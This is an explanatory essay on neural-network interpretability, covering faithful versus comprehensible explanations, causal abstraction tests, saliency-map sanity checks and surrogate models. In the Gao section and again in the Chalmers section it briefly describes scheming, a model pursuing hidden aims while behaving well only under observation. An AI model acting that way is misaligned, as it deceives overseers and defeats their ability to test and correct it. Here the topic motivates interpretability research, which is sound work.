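# Whether explaining an AI model requires its true mechanism, and what follows if people cannot understand that mechanism

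## What it means to explain a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. People write the training procedure but not the weights, so nobody knows in advance what method the finished network will use. Interpretability research tries to explain what trained networks do. Researchers can read every weight, repeat every step of a calculation, and stop at any point to inspect the intermediate numbers. Most sciences, including neuroscience, lack this kind of access to what they study.

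This complete access still does not explain why a network behaves as it does. In Nautilus, the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein gives the example of AlexNet, a network that labels photographs finely enough to separate a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian. Anyone can print out its more than 60 million weights, but the printout will not show how the network distinguishes the two breeds. Current systems are far larger, with hundreds of billions of weights according to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). Does an explanation of such a system have to describe the computation it actually performs, or is a simpler account enough if it predicts the outputs? And what can people still do if the real computation is too complicated or too foreign for them to follow?

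A medical project from the mid-1990s shows why a hidden rule can matter. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks were the most accurate models in the study. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method (the score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor). Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which said that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care was so effective. A hospital that used the rule to send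 asthmatics home would have removed the treatment that lowered their death rate. Nobody found the rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They knew ways to repair that fault, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other rules of the kind the networks contained, perhaps one about pregnant women. More testing on hospital records would not have exposed such rules, since the records contain the same patterns.

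### The parts of a network

A network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output, called the neuron's activation, goes to neurons in the next layer. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero, which would make the activation 0. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Almost all of the arithmetic is this simple, but there is a great deal of it.

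Researchers therefore look for larger units. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing that activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Such a neuron would be easy to interpret, but many real neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, so researchers now mostly look for features in patterns across many neurons. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that a researcher proposes as the cause of a given behaviour.

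Researchers usually test such claims with an intervention, in which they change an activation, let the calculation continue, and see how the output changes. Without an intervention, the evidence is only a correlation. For example, a second program could detect information about asthma in a network's activations even if that information plays no part in the prediction. Barez and colleagues point out that even a successful intervention leaves room for doubt, because the circuit a researcher has found may be one of several that contribute to the same behaviour.

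A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that a researcher fits to imitate a network's outputs and then uses to explain the network without examining its internals. The pneumonia researchers had weaker evidence because their rules came from the patient records rather than the network's outputs. The rules were evidence about the network only to the extent that two models trained on the same records learn the same things.

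A network's mechanism is the series of steps and intermediate quantities it uses to turn an input into an output, described at a higher level than individual multiplications.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system, and He et al. apply them to neural networks. They illustrate the levels with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes, which is sums. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. To add 89 and 12 in decimal, a register adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 8, 1 and the carried 1 to get 10, which makes the total 101. A register that works in binary adds 1011001 and 1100 instead, and reaches the same total through different intermediate results. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry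 out the steps, such as gears or silicon.

The same scheme applies to a language model that makes its verbs agree with their subjects. At the computational level, one claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim might be that it finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the verb form. At the implementation level, a researcher identifies the neurons that encode singular and plural. Neurons count as hardware here, although they are numbers in a program that runs on chips.

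Researchers normally assume they can explain a neural network without examining the chips it runs on, which is reasonable but not always safe. Bornstein recounts how, in 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design an electronic circuit by repeated trial and rearrangement. The finished circuit told two audio tones apart almost perfectly, but it included components that weren't connected to the rest and stopped working properly without them. Thompson eventually found that the design relied on slight electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts, so even a correct wiring diagram would have left out the mechanism.

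He and colleagues think full understanding needs all three levels, and they observe that interpretability research has so far worked mostly on implementation, with some work on algorithms. The dispute over true mechanisms is largely about the algorithmic level, because two systems can compute the same thing using different algorithms.

### Faithful explanations and comprehensible ones

Two programs can sort a list of numbers in different ways. Program A finds the smallest number, moves it to a new list, and repeats this until the original list is empty. Program B splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by comparing the numbers at their fronts. Given 5, 2, 9, 1, program A picks out 1, 2, 5 and 9 in that order. Program B splits the list into 5, 2 and 9, 1, sorts these into 2, 5 and 1, 9, and merges them into 1, 2, 5, 9. The two programs return the same sorted list for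 every input, so someone who uses a description of A to explain B can predict every output of B but will be wrong about how B produces it.

Whether the mistake matters depends on the question. It is harmless if someone only wants to know the output. But someone who uses the description of A to estimate how long B takes to sort a million numbers will expect about 500 billion comparisons, when B needs about 20 million. And if someone replaces B's half-list 2, 5 with 2, 7 partway through the sort, the result is 1, 2, 7, 9. No one could predict this from the description of A, because A never makes half-lists.

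Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines the second standard layer by layer. An explanation is faithful at layer *i* to the extent that its intermediate values *s*ᵢ are close to the network's activations *x*ᵢ on a given distribution of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness is thus a matter of degree and depends on the range of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which supplies a formal test of such a match, also treats faithfulness as graded, because some safety uses may need a perfect match while other uses do not.

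The word "faithful" can refer to either standard. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe it at one point as being true to the model's behaviour and at another as accurately reflecting the model's logic. The sorting programs show that an explanation can meet one of these standards but not the other. The paper's warning that a convincing but false explanation gives people unfounded confidence in a system applies to both meanings.

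Neither standard requires that anyone be able to follow the explanation. A complete listing of a network's weights, with instructions for the arithmetic, reproduces every output and every intermediate number. This listing is completely faithful, but a reader learns nothing from it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a strict sense of transparency in which a person can step through all of a model's calculations in reasonable time. For AlexNet, calculating the output for one photograph would take nearly two years without sleep, at one multiplication per second and with each weight used only once. The reader would then have to start again for the next photograph. An explanation is comprehensible only if a person can follow it and then use it to answer new questions about the network.

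Whether people can understand a full listing of a model depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton notes that a long enough list of rules can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. When a model is small and its parts have plain meanings, the listing can be comprehensible. Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia records with a model that adds up contributions to a patient's risk, one for each of 46 facts such as age or heart rate and ten more for pairs of facts. Each contribution is a graph, and a doctor can look through all 56. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could redraw or delete it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed a similar drop, and the researchers suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason there too. These findings gave some support to the earlier worry about further hidden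 rules. The model was also the most accurate of the five they compared, which did not include a neural network.

Followers of what Madsen and colleagues call the intrinsic approach believe that people can explain only models designed to be explainable. In the opposing approach, post hoc explanation, people try to explain networks after training, even though nobody designed them to be explainable. Most of the argument about true mechanisms concerns such networks.

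### Explaining and interpreting

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a listing of a network's weights is an explanation. They take four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and apply each to a network that grades breast tissue density in mammograms. On the oldest account, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. The network's weights and layout serve as the laws, the pixel values of one mammogram are the facts, and the grade follows by arithmetic. A network with more weights requires a longer deduction, but it can still be explained this way. They conclude that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but never makes the network less explainable. Understanding also depends on the reader, so an engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist cannot.

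Erasmus and colleagues use the word "interpretation" for what a person does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. One method is to narrow what is being explained. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of its input, |*x*|. For someone who cares only about positive inputs, "it returns the input unchanged" is simpler and exactly right, though it fails at −1. Another method is approximation, which surrogate models use. If the network computes a function *f*(*x*), the interpreter looks for a more readable function *g*(*x*) that keeps the total squared difference, ∫(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*, small. A decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, can approximate a network as closely as one likes. But they report that trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, which makes them hard to understand despite their familiar form.

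Some philosophers tie explanation to its audience, and they would object that an account which enlightens nobody is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not understand, and that doing so is an ordinary part of learning. They concede that their view admits many explanations that readers will find bad or dissatisfying. Whether these accounts are called explanations matters little. Their scheme is useful because it pairs a complete explanation that nobody can follow with a readable one that someone makes from it, so the dispute becomes one about what the readable version has to preserve. Their measure of approximation is permissive about this. It compares *f* and *g* only by their outputs, so a description of program A would get a perfect score as an interpretation of program B if the two programs gave the same outputs.

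### Three positions and four questions

One view is that an explanation must match the computation the network performs, because an account that matches only the outputs may fail on untested inputs or changes. A second view is that an approximate or higher-level account is enough, as long as it predicts the behaviour that matters for the purpose at hand. A third view is that researchers can capture a mechanism accurately, in a form they can test and use, without anyone understanding it.

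These positions divide on four questions. The first is whether a network has a single true mechanism. Barez and colleagues list this as an open problem, because several descriptions can each fit all the intervention results. The second is how far people can state the mechanisms of trained networks, as opposed to small ones built for study. The third is whether networks use concepts that people lack, so that a correct account could not be translated into human terms. The fourth is what an accurate account of the mechanism allows people to do that a merely predictive one does not. Many researchers assume that an accurate account makes AI systems safer, but Barez and colleagues call this largely untested.

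## The view that an explanation must match the computation

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose a network has learned to label leap years, and someone explains it with the shorter rule "divisible by 4". A researcher could test this explanation on every year from 1901 to 2099 and find no disagreement, whether or not the network has learned the exception. Any disagreement would first appear at 2100, which a researcher would think to test only if they already suspected that the network treats century years differently. Testing every input is impossible for a language model, which accepts far more than anyone could try. Someone who knows the network's steps can see whether any of them deals with century years.

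The main reason for wanting an explanation to match the computation is that knowing a network's steps gives researchers evidence about inputs they haven't tried, which outputs alone don't provide. The network will often use the same steps on those inputs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers check the steps on a limited range of inputs, and a part of the network that was idle on all of them may become active on others. But knowing the steps helps researchers decide what to try next.

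### The Explanatory View

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this preference into a claim about what trained networks contain. On their Explanatory View, a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs that were not in its training data, contains an explanation of its own predictions. They contrast this with an older view on which a network is like an oracle that has absorbed many examples, and the only reason to believe its predictions is its track record.

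The argument depends on compression. Anyone who has the equation for a pendulum and its starting position can work out where it will be at any moment without a long table of positions. Regularities in data make this compression possible. A network that had only memorised its examples would have nothing to apply to new ones, so a network that generalises must have learned regularities, and these must be present in it as structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of that structure the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is then good to the extent that its intermediate steps match the ur-explanation.

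Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. They illustrate the second and third conditions with examples. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but leaves out the causal steps. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a causal chain that starts with something that doesn't exist. An explanation of a network can fail in the same ways if it identifies a real neuron without showing how it affects the output, or gives a series of steps that includes one the network never performs.

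They use three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to decide whether a step is real. The neuron from the previous section that is active at the word "blue" passes the first test if its activation carries information about whether the word is "blue". It passes the second if removing that information makes the network worse at its task. It passes the third if the network tends to treat something red as blue after a researcher copies the "blue" activation into a sentence about it. The third test is included because something that represents a property must also be able to misrepresent it.

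The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a network has structure to the claim that it has one ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. They apply it first to networks, whose success on new data would be a miracle if their internal structure matched nothing in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the network's own. The second application is more convincing because anyone can check the activations directly. But neither application shows that only one explanation could succeed, and rival explanations can pass the same test.

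They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. Such a network still has an ur-explanation, though perhaps not an interesting one. They offer a further conjecture about whether people could follow it, but do not defend that conjecture.

### Parts that correspond to real parts

Philosophers of neuroscience had already argued for a similar standard. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver holds that researchers explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what they do and how they are organised. He also proposes an experimental test for whether something is part of the mechanism: changing the part should change the phenomenon, and bringing about the phenomenon should change the part. For instance, if a brain region is involved in remembering, damaging it should impair memory, and it should become active when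 people remember.

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) applies this to mathematical models. It requires the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations. One model it rejects as an explanation describes finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, switch to a mirror-image movement once they go fast enough. The model is a short equation that predicts this switch, and predicts that people who start with the mirror-image movement will not switch. None of its terms stands for a muscle, a nerve or a brain region, so Kaplan and Craver regard it as a compact description of behaviour that still needs explaining. They allow a model to leave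 out parts of the mechanism, as long as the parts it includes correspond to something in the mechanism.

Kästner and Crook (2024) apply these ideas to AI in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They object to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers answer separate questions about a system with separate methods and never combine the answers into an account of how the whole system works. They think safety requires such an account, and they recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover how an organism's parts work together.

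AI researchers have better access to their subject than biologists do, but its parts are harder to identify. Biologists often start from parts they can see, such as cells and organs. A single neuron in a network often has no single meaning, so AI researchers have to propose what the parts are before they can ask what the parts do.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts that an explanation should match the model and concludes that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings. Her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. Any explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. A surrogate model that agrees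 with the original 90% of the time is wrong about 100 patients in every 1,000. A hospital could find those 100 by comparing the two models' outputs. It is harder to check whether the surrogate correctly explains the other 900 outputs, because two models can reach the same output for different reasons.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to COMPAS scores and reported that race affected them even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that the relationship between the scores and age seems to be curved. If a model assumes the wrong curve, it will misjudge the effect of age, and when one racial group is younger on average, part of that error can appear as an effect of race. Without claiming that COMPAS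 is fair, she argues that ProPublica's model may use a variable that COMPAS ignores, and that outsiders cannot determine whether it does while the formula is secret.

Rudin instead proposes building models that people can read from the start. One such model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 factors.

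Rudin's premise that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model is correct if faithfulness means matching the model's outputs. A surrogate that gives the same output as the model on every input computes the same function, so people could use it instead. But this hardly counts against looking for explanations. If researchers found a readable rule that exactly reproduced a network's outputs, a hospital could use the rule, which is the result Rudin wants.

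The premise does not hold for explanations that cover only part of a model. For example, the statement "changing the asthma entry never changes this model's output" could be completely true, and it would be useful to a doctor, even though it leaves out too much for anyone to calculate a patient's risk from it.

Rudin's practical advice still holds despite this objection, because the surrogates people use do differ from their models in ways nobody has worked out. The advice is easiest to follow when the input is a record with a modest number of meaningful entries, such as a defendant's or a pneumonia patient's. A language model's input is a string of text, and nobody has a short list of readable rules that could do the model's job. For such models, the question is whether an explanation can be accurate if it covers the whole computation but leaves out most of the detail.

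### Testing a proposed mechanism

*Causal Abstraction* treats both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the others. The network's variables are its activations, and there may be billions of them. The explanation is an algorithm with a few variables, such as "the sum of the first two numbers".

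The researcher then proposes an alignment between the two. An alignment assigns a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, with a translation from the activations of that group to a value of the variable. Neurons outside all the groups are left out of the comparison. Write *L* for the network, *H* for the algorithm and *i* for an intervention on the network. Let *τ* translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let *ω* translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

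*τ*(*L*ᵢ) = *H*_*ω*(*i*)

for every intervention that the alignment covers. On the left, the researcher changes the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the change first, makes it in the algorithm and lets the algorithm run. Both routes must end in the same place.

An interchange intervention tests this by replacing activations with ones the network produced on another input, because the network might never produce arbitrarily chosen values by itself. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations of the chosen neurons, then runs it on a base input, overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values, and lets the calculation finish. The researcher then makes the matching change in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

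The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds *c*. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input (4, 5, 7), which gives 16. Using the source value of *a* + *b*, which is 9, in the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the hypothesis predicts that the network will output 12 after the swap.

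If the neurons held *b* + *c*, the output would be 13, because the swap would bring in 5 + 7 = 12 and the network would add the base value of *a*, which is 1. If the neurons played no part in the sum, the output would stay at 6. All these networks add correctly, so ordinary testing could not distinguish them.

The choice of inputs matters. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the first network would output 9 + 3 = 12 and the second 1 + 11 = 12, and the test would reveal nothing. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy:

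IIA = E_{*i*∼*P*} [ **1**( out(*L*ᵢ) = out(*H*_*ω*(*i*)) ) ]

Here *P* is the distribution from which the researcher draws interventions, "out" is the output in the algorithm's terms, and **1** equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so the average is between 0 and 1. Suppose the neurons hold *b* + *c* but the researcher believes they hold *a* + *b*, and all six numbers are random digits from 0 to 9. The mistaken explanation is 100% accurate on ordinary inputs but 6.7% accurate on swaps, where the outputs agree only when *a* and *c* change by the same amount between base and source. If the source is always the same as the base, a swap changes nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

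Some popular methods do not describe a network's internal computation, so their explanations cannot be tested against it. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to a given one. As *Causal Abstraction* notes, LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, and its developers present this as an advantage.

The paper also has an example that bears on Rudin's premise. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair in turn and compares the two answers. The researchers built a small network by hand to do this. With three possible shapes in four positions there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources. In the paper's accompanying code, the network and algorithm agree in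 every case covered. The network's activations reflect how far apart the numerical codes for two shapes are, while the algorithm keeps only "same" or "different". Nobody could reconstruct the activations from the algorithm, yet it correctly predicts the result of every one of these interventions. An explanation can therefore discard detail and still be exactly faithful within a stated range. Within that range people could also use the algorithm in place of the network, as Rudin would expect.

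Networks that learn the task from examples are harder to explain, because nothing in their weights indicates that they follow the same algorithm. Researchers could show a match only after searching for a new set of coordinates for the activations. Having so much freedom to choose how the algorithm aligns with the activations makes it easier for wrong explanations to pass.

Another example in the paper shows how easily a sensible simplification can go wrong. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with three neurons. One computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, both replacing negative results with zero. The third computes *x*₁ + *x*₂. The output is half the sum of the three activations. For 7 and 4, the activations are 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. The paper simplifies this to an algorithm that checks whether the first number is at least as large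 as the second and then returns the larger one, which gives the correct output for every input. If the first two activations for (7, 4) are replaced with those for (5, 4), which are 1 and 0, the algorithm still predicts 7, because the first number is larger in both inputs. But the network returns half of 1 + 0 + 11, which is 6, because its output depends on the size of the difference and not only on which number is larger. The paper presents the simplification as an exact abstraction, but it is exact only if nobody intervenes on the comparison.

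Passing the test does not make an explanation informative either. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a related test, points out that one can always rewrite a function as a lookup table of its results, which is accurate but explains nothing.

### Explanations that survived random weights

A cruder test is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the layer nearest the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its saliency maps should change substantially. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from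 Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the team randomised the higher layers.

The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new ones. Some methods still produced maps much like those for properly trained networks. The researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a photograph without using a trained network, and the two can look very similar. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may believe the network relied on the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

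Later work criticised the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued, and showed with simple tasks of their own, that some of the results came from the choice of tasks. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising layers from the output downwards preserves much of the information in the lower layers, so a map may rightly stay similar. These criticisms make it unsafe to rank the methods by their test results, but they don't show that a map is right because it looks right.

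The same problem reappeared with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers often score these features automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about cooking", and the score measures how well that description predicts where else the feature will be active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with versions whose weights were random. In many settings, features from the random and trained networks got similar scores, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both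 about equally well.

The likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. A network with random weights scrambles its input, but different words still produce different activations, and an autoencoder can pick these out. In an earlier experiment that supports this, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a small random transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). They found many features that responded to a single word, along with others that they could not make sense of. Trained networks may therefore contain richer features that do not raise the automatic scores. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing trained networks with random ones.

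The result is stronger evidence against the score than against sparse autoencoders. A description that predicts when a feature is active passes only the first of Harding's tests and does not show whether the network uses the feature.

### Full understanding as a goal

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the most demanding version of this position in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He wants researchers to keep trying to understand networks fully, though some others in the field had turned to more modest and immediately useful work. He gives two practical reasons.

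One argument is that understanding a model makes its faults easier to find. A programmer with a broken program can add commands that print certain values, then run it again. Each run gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer halt the program and inspect everything, which often exposes mistaken assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. Gao thinks this difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. His example is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while behaving well under observation. A schemer and an honest model could give the same answers in every test, just as the two leap-year rules agree for 199 years.

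Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until the fault disappears cannot predict when it will return. Researchers who know why a safety method works can judge which changes to a model would make the method fail, and they may get a warning before it does.

The comparison with a debugger describes what success would bring, but it is not evidence that success is possible. A debugger displays named variables in code that a programmer wrote, and a network has neither. The argument about future systems also holds only if mechanisms recur from one model to the next. Gao hopes that researchers will find recurring patterns as they study small models, but he does not show that they will, and he admits that full understanding might be impossible.

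One reader replied to the essay that AI systems take in much of the detail of the world, and no person can hold all of it. Gao's defenders might accept a person being able to answer any single question, given enough time. The reader objects that such an answer is safe only if nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, and someone would have to examine the whole network to rule that out. Interventions are also less decisive than they seem. When researchers disable one component, others sometimes make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair, so the disabled component appears less important than it was. The reader still wants the research to continue, partly because it seems more likely than other approaches to carry over to very different systems.

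Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of faithfulness the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. In one test, they replace all activations outside a proposed circuit with average values and check that the behaviour survives. Gao's team has used this test on networks trained to have few connections. If only a perfect match counted, the standard could not separate a good attempt from a bad one.

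### How close a match is close enough

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (May 2026) develops a graded standard. The layer-by-layer comparison from the previous section assumes that layers are the natural steps of a computation. The paper doubts this, since a network can spread one step over several layers and designers can rearrange layers without changing what the network computes. It compares components instead, where a component is any part that the researcher has singled out. From the explanation of a component *f*, a reader must be able to reconstruct a version *f*\* of what the component does, with

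*d*(*f*, *f*\*) ≤ *ε*.

The distance *d* measures the error in the reconstruction, and the user chooses the tolerance *ε*. The user can also restrict *d* to the inputs that matter for a given purpose, or include interventions in it. According to the paper, the best explanation is the shortest one whose error is within *ε*, and an explanation with a larger error is unacceptable, however short.

This standard is stricter than a limit on the error in the final output, because each component has to pass. When *ε* = 0, combining the reconstructed components reproduces the behaviour of the whole, but a larger tolerance does not guarantee this because errors can accumulate. For example, if a calculation has 100 successive steps and each returns 99% of the value it should, the final result is about 37% of the correct one. Researchers who allow an error in each component therefore have to check the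 whole as well.

The tolerance also has to suit the purpose. The leap-year calendar repeats every 400 years, and the rule "divides by 4" gives the wrong answer for three years in each cycle, an error rate of 0.75%. Even a tolerance of 1%, averaged over all years, would accept an explanation that omits the century exception.

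## The view that an approximate or higher-level account is enough

A company that prints diaries for the next ten years can treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year without error, and the exception for century years would only complicate the rule. Many people similarly accept an explanation of a neural network that leaves out most of the mechanism, or even misdescribes it, if it correctly answers the questions they need to ask.

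Some people who hold this view think that few purposes of an explanation require the whole mechanism. They could keep this opinion even if a complete account of every network were available. Others think researchers should make the best of partial accounts because nobody will ever have a complete account of a large network. They would have to reconsider if someone produced one.

### Explanations as answers to questions

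The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that what the question means depends on the fact being asked about, the alternatives to it, and a standard of relevance, which the wording may leave unstated. Suppose a bank's network rejects Maria's loan application. If she asks why it rejected her instead of approving her, the answer may be that her income is too low. If she asks why it approved her brother, who earns the same, but not her, the answer must be different, perhaps that he asked for a smaller loan. An engineer could ask Maria's first question in the same words but want to know which neurons lowered her score. On van Fraassen's account, none of these answers is more of a real explanation than the others.

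This supports leaving out the mechanism when the question isn't about it. It doesn't justify a false answer, because anyone who answers "her income is too low" is claiming that this is true and that it made the difference. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on what counts as relevant, so the positions of the planets could explain someone's date of death to a person who asks an astrologer's question. A person's purpose can determine which of a network's causes are worth mentioning, but not whether something is a cause.

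People explain each other's actions by beliefs and goals without knowing anything about neurons, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this works for machines too. Someone playing chess against a computer can assume that it wants to win and has registered a threat to its queen, and so predict that it will rescue the queen. The same prediction works for programs with different code. Dennett thought that any system people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and goals. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), wants researchers to explain AI systems in these terms. One challenge he sets is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers likely.

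Chalmers would use a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and Gao's worry about scheming models shows why that may be necessary. The explanations "it wants to help" and "it wants to look helpful while people are watching" can fit the same test results, so a convenient higher-level explanation in terms of goals can still be wrong.

### Useful falsehoods

Some defenders of approximate explanations also accept explanations that are false about the mechanism. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to critics who regard surrogate models as rationalisations, which offer plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. He agrees that a surrogate computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. But he denies that it therefore provides little understanding, because good scientific models have the same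 two faults.

His main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to the amount of gas *n* and its temperature *T* (*R* is a constant). The theory behind it assumes that molecules take up almost no room and never attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the law agrees to within half a percent with the van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions. When the same gas is squeezed into half a litre, the law gives about 50 times normal air pressure and the van der Waals equation about 40. Physicists still use the ideal gas law because they know roughly where it stops working.

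In another of Fleisher's examples, the false assumptions remove causes that matter. Vampire bats often feed others that have failed to find food, and biologists use a model in which animals repeatedly choose whether to return favours to explain how this habit could have evolved. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which leaves out chance and sexual reproduction. Both affect real bats, but omitting them makes it easier to see that sharing food is beneficial in the long run.

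Fleisher thinks LIME, a surrogate method that fits a simple model around a single input, works in the same way. Suppose a network approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 and owes less than £20,000, and an applicant earns £29,000 and owes £5,000. LIME makes many small changes to her details, records the network's decisions and fits a weighted sum to them. Small changes to her income can alter the decision but small changes to her debts can't, so income gets a large weight and debt gets none. This misdescribes the network, which rejects anyone who owes £20,000 or more. But the applicant wants to know how to get the loan, and she can still learn from LIME's explanation that a small rise in income would be enough.

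The comparison seems convincing here because the example states the network's rule, so anyone can see when it becomes wrong to ignore debt. Nobody knows the corresponding rule for a real network. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero knows that it isn't zero, but someone who sees a zero next to "debt" in a chart may well conclude that the network ignores debt. Fleisher admits that LIME and similar methods often give different results about which features mattered for the same decision, and he claims only that there is no objection to them in principle. He also says that when a bank must give a rejected applicant a reason, it must be what actually caused the decision. This is a large concession, because a surrogate can reproduce a decision and still be wrong about the reason for it.

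*SIDEs* (2024) examines whether the methods in use meet the standard that Fleisher's defence needs, and concludes that the leading ones are prone to fail as idealisations. These include methods that rank features by importance, such as LIME, and methods that tell people what change would have led to a different decision.

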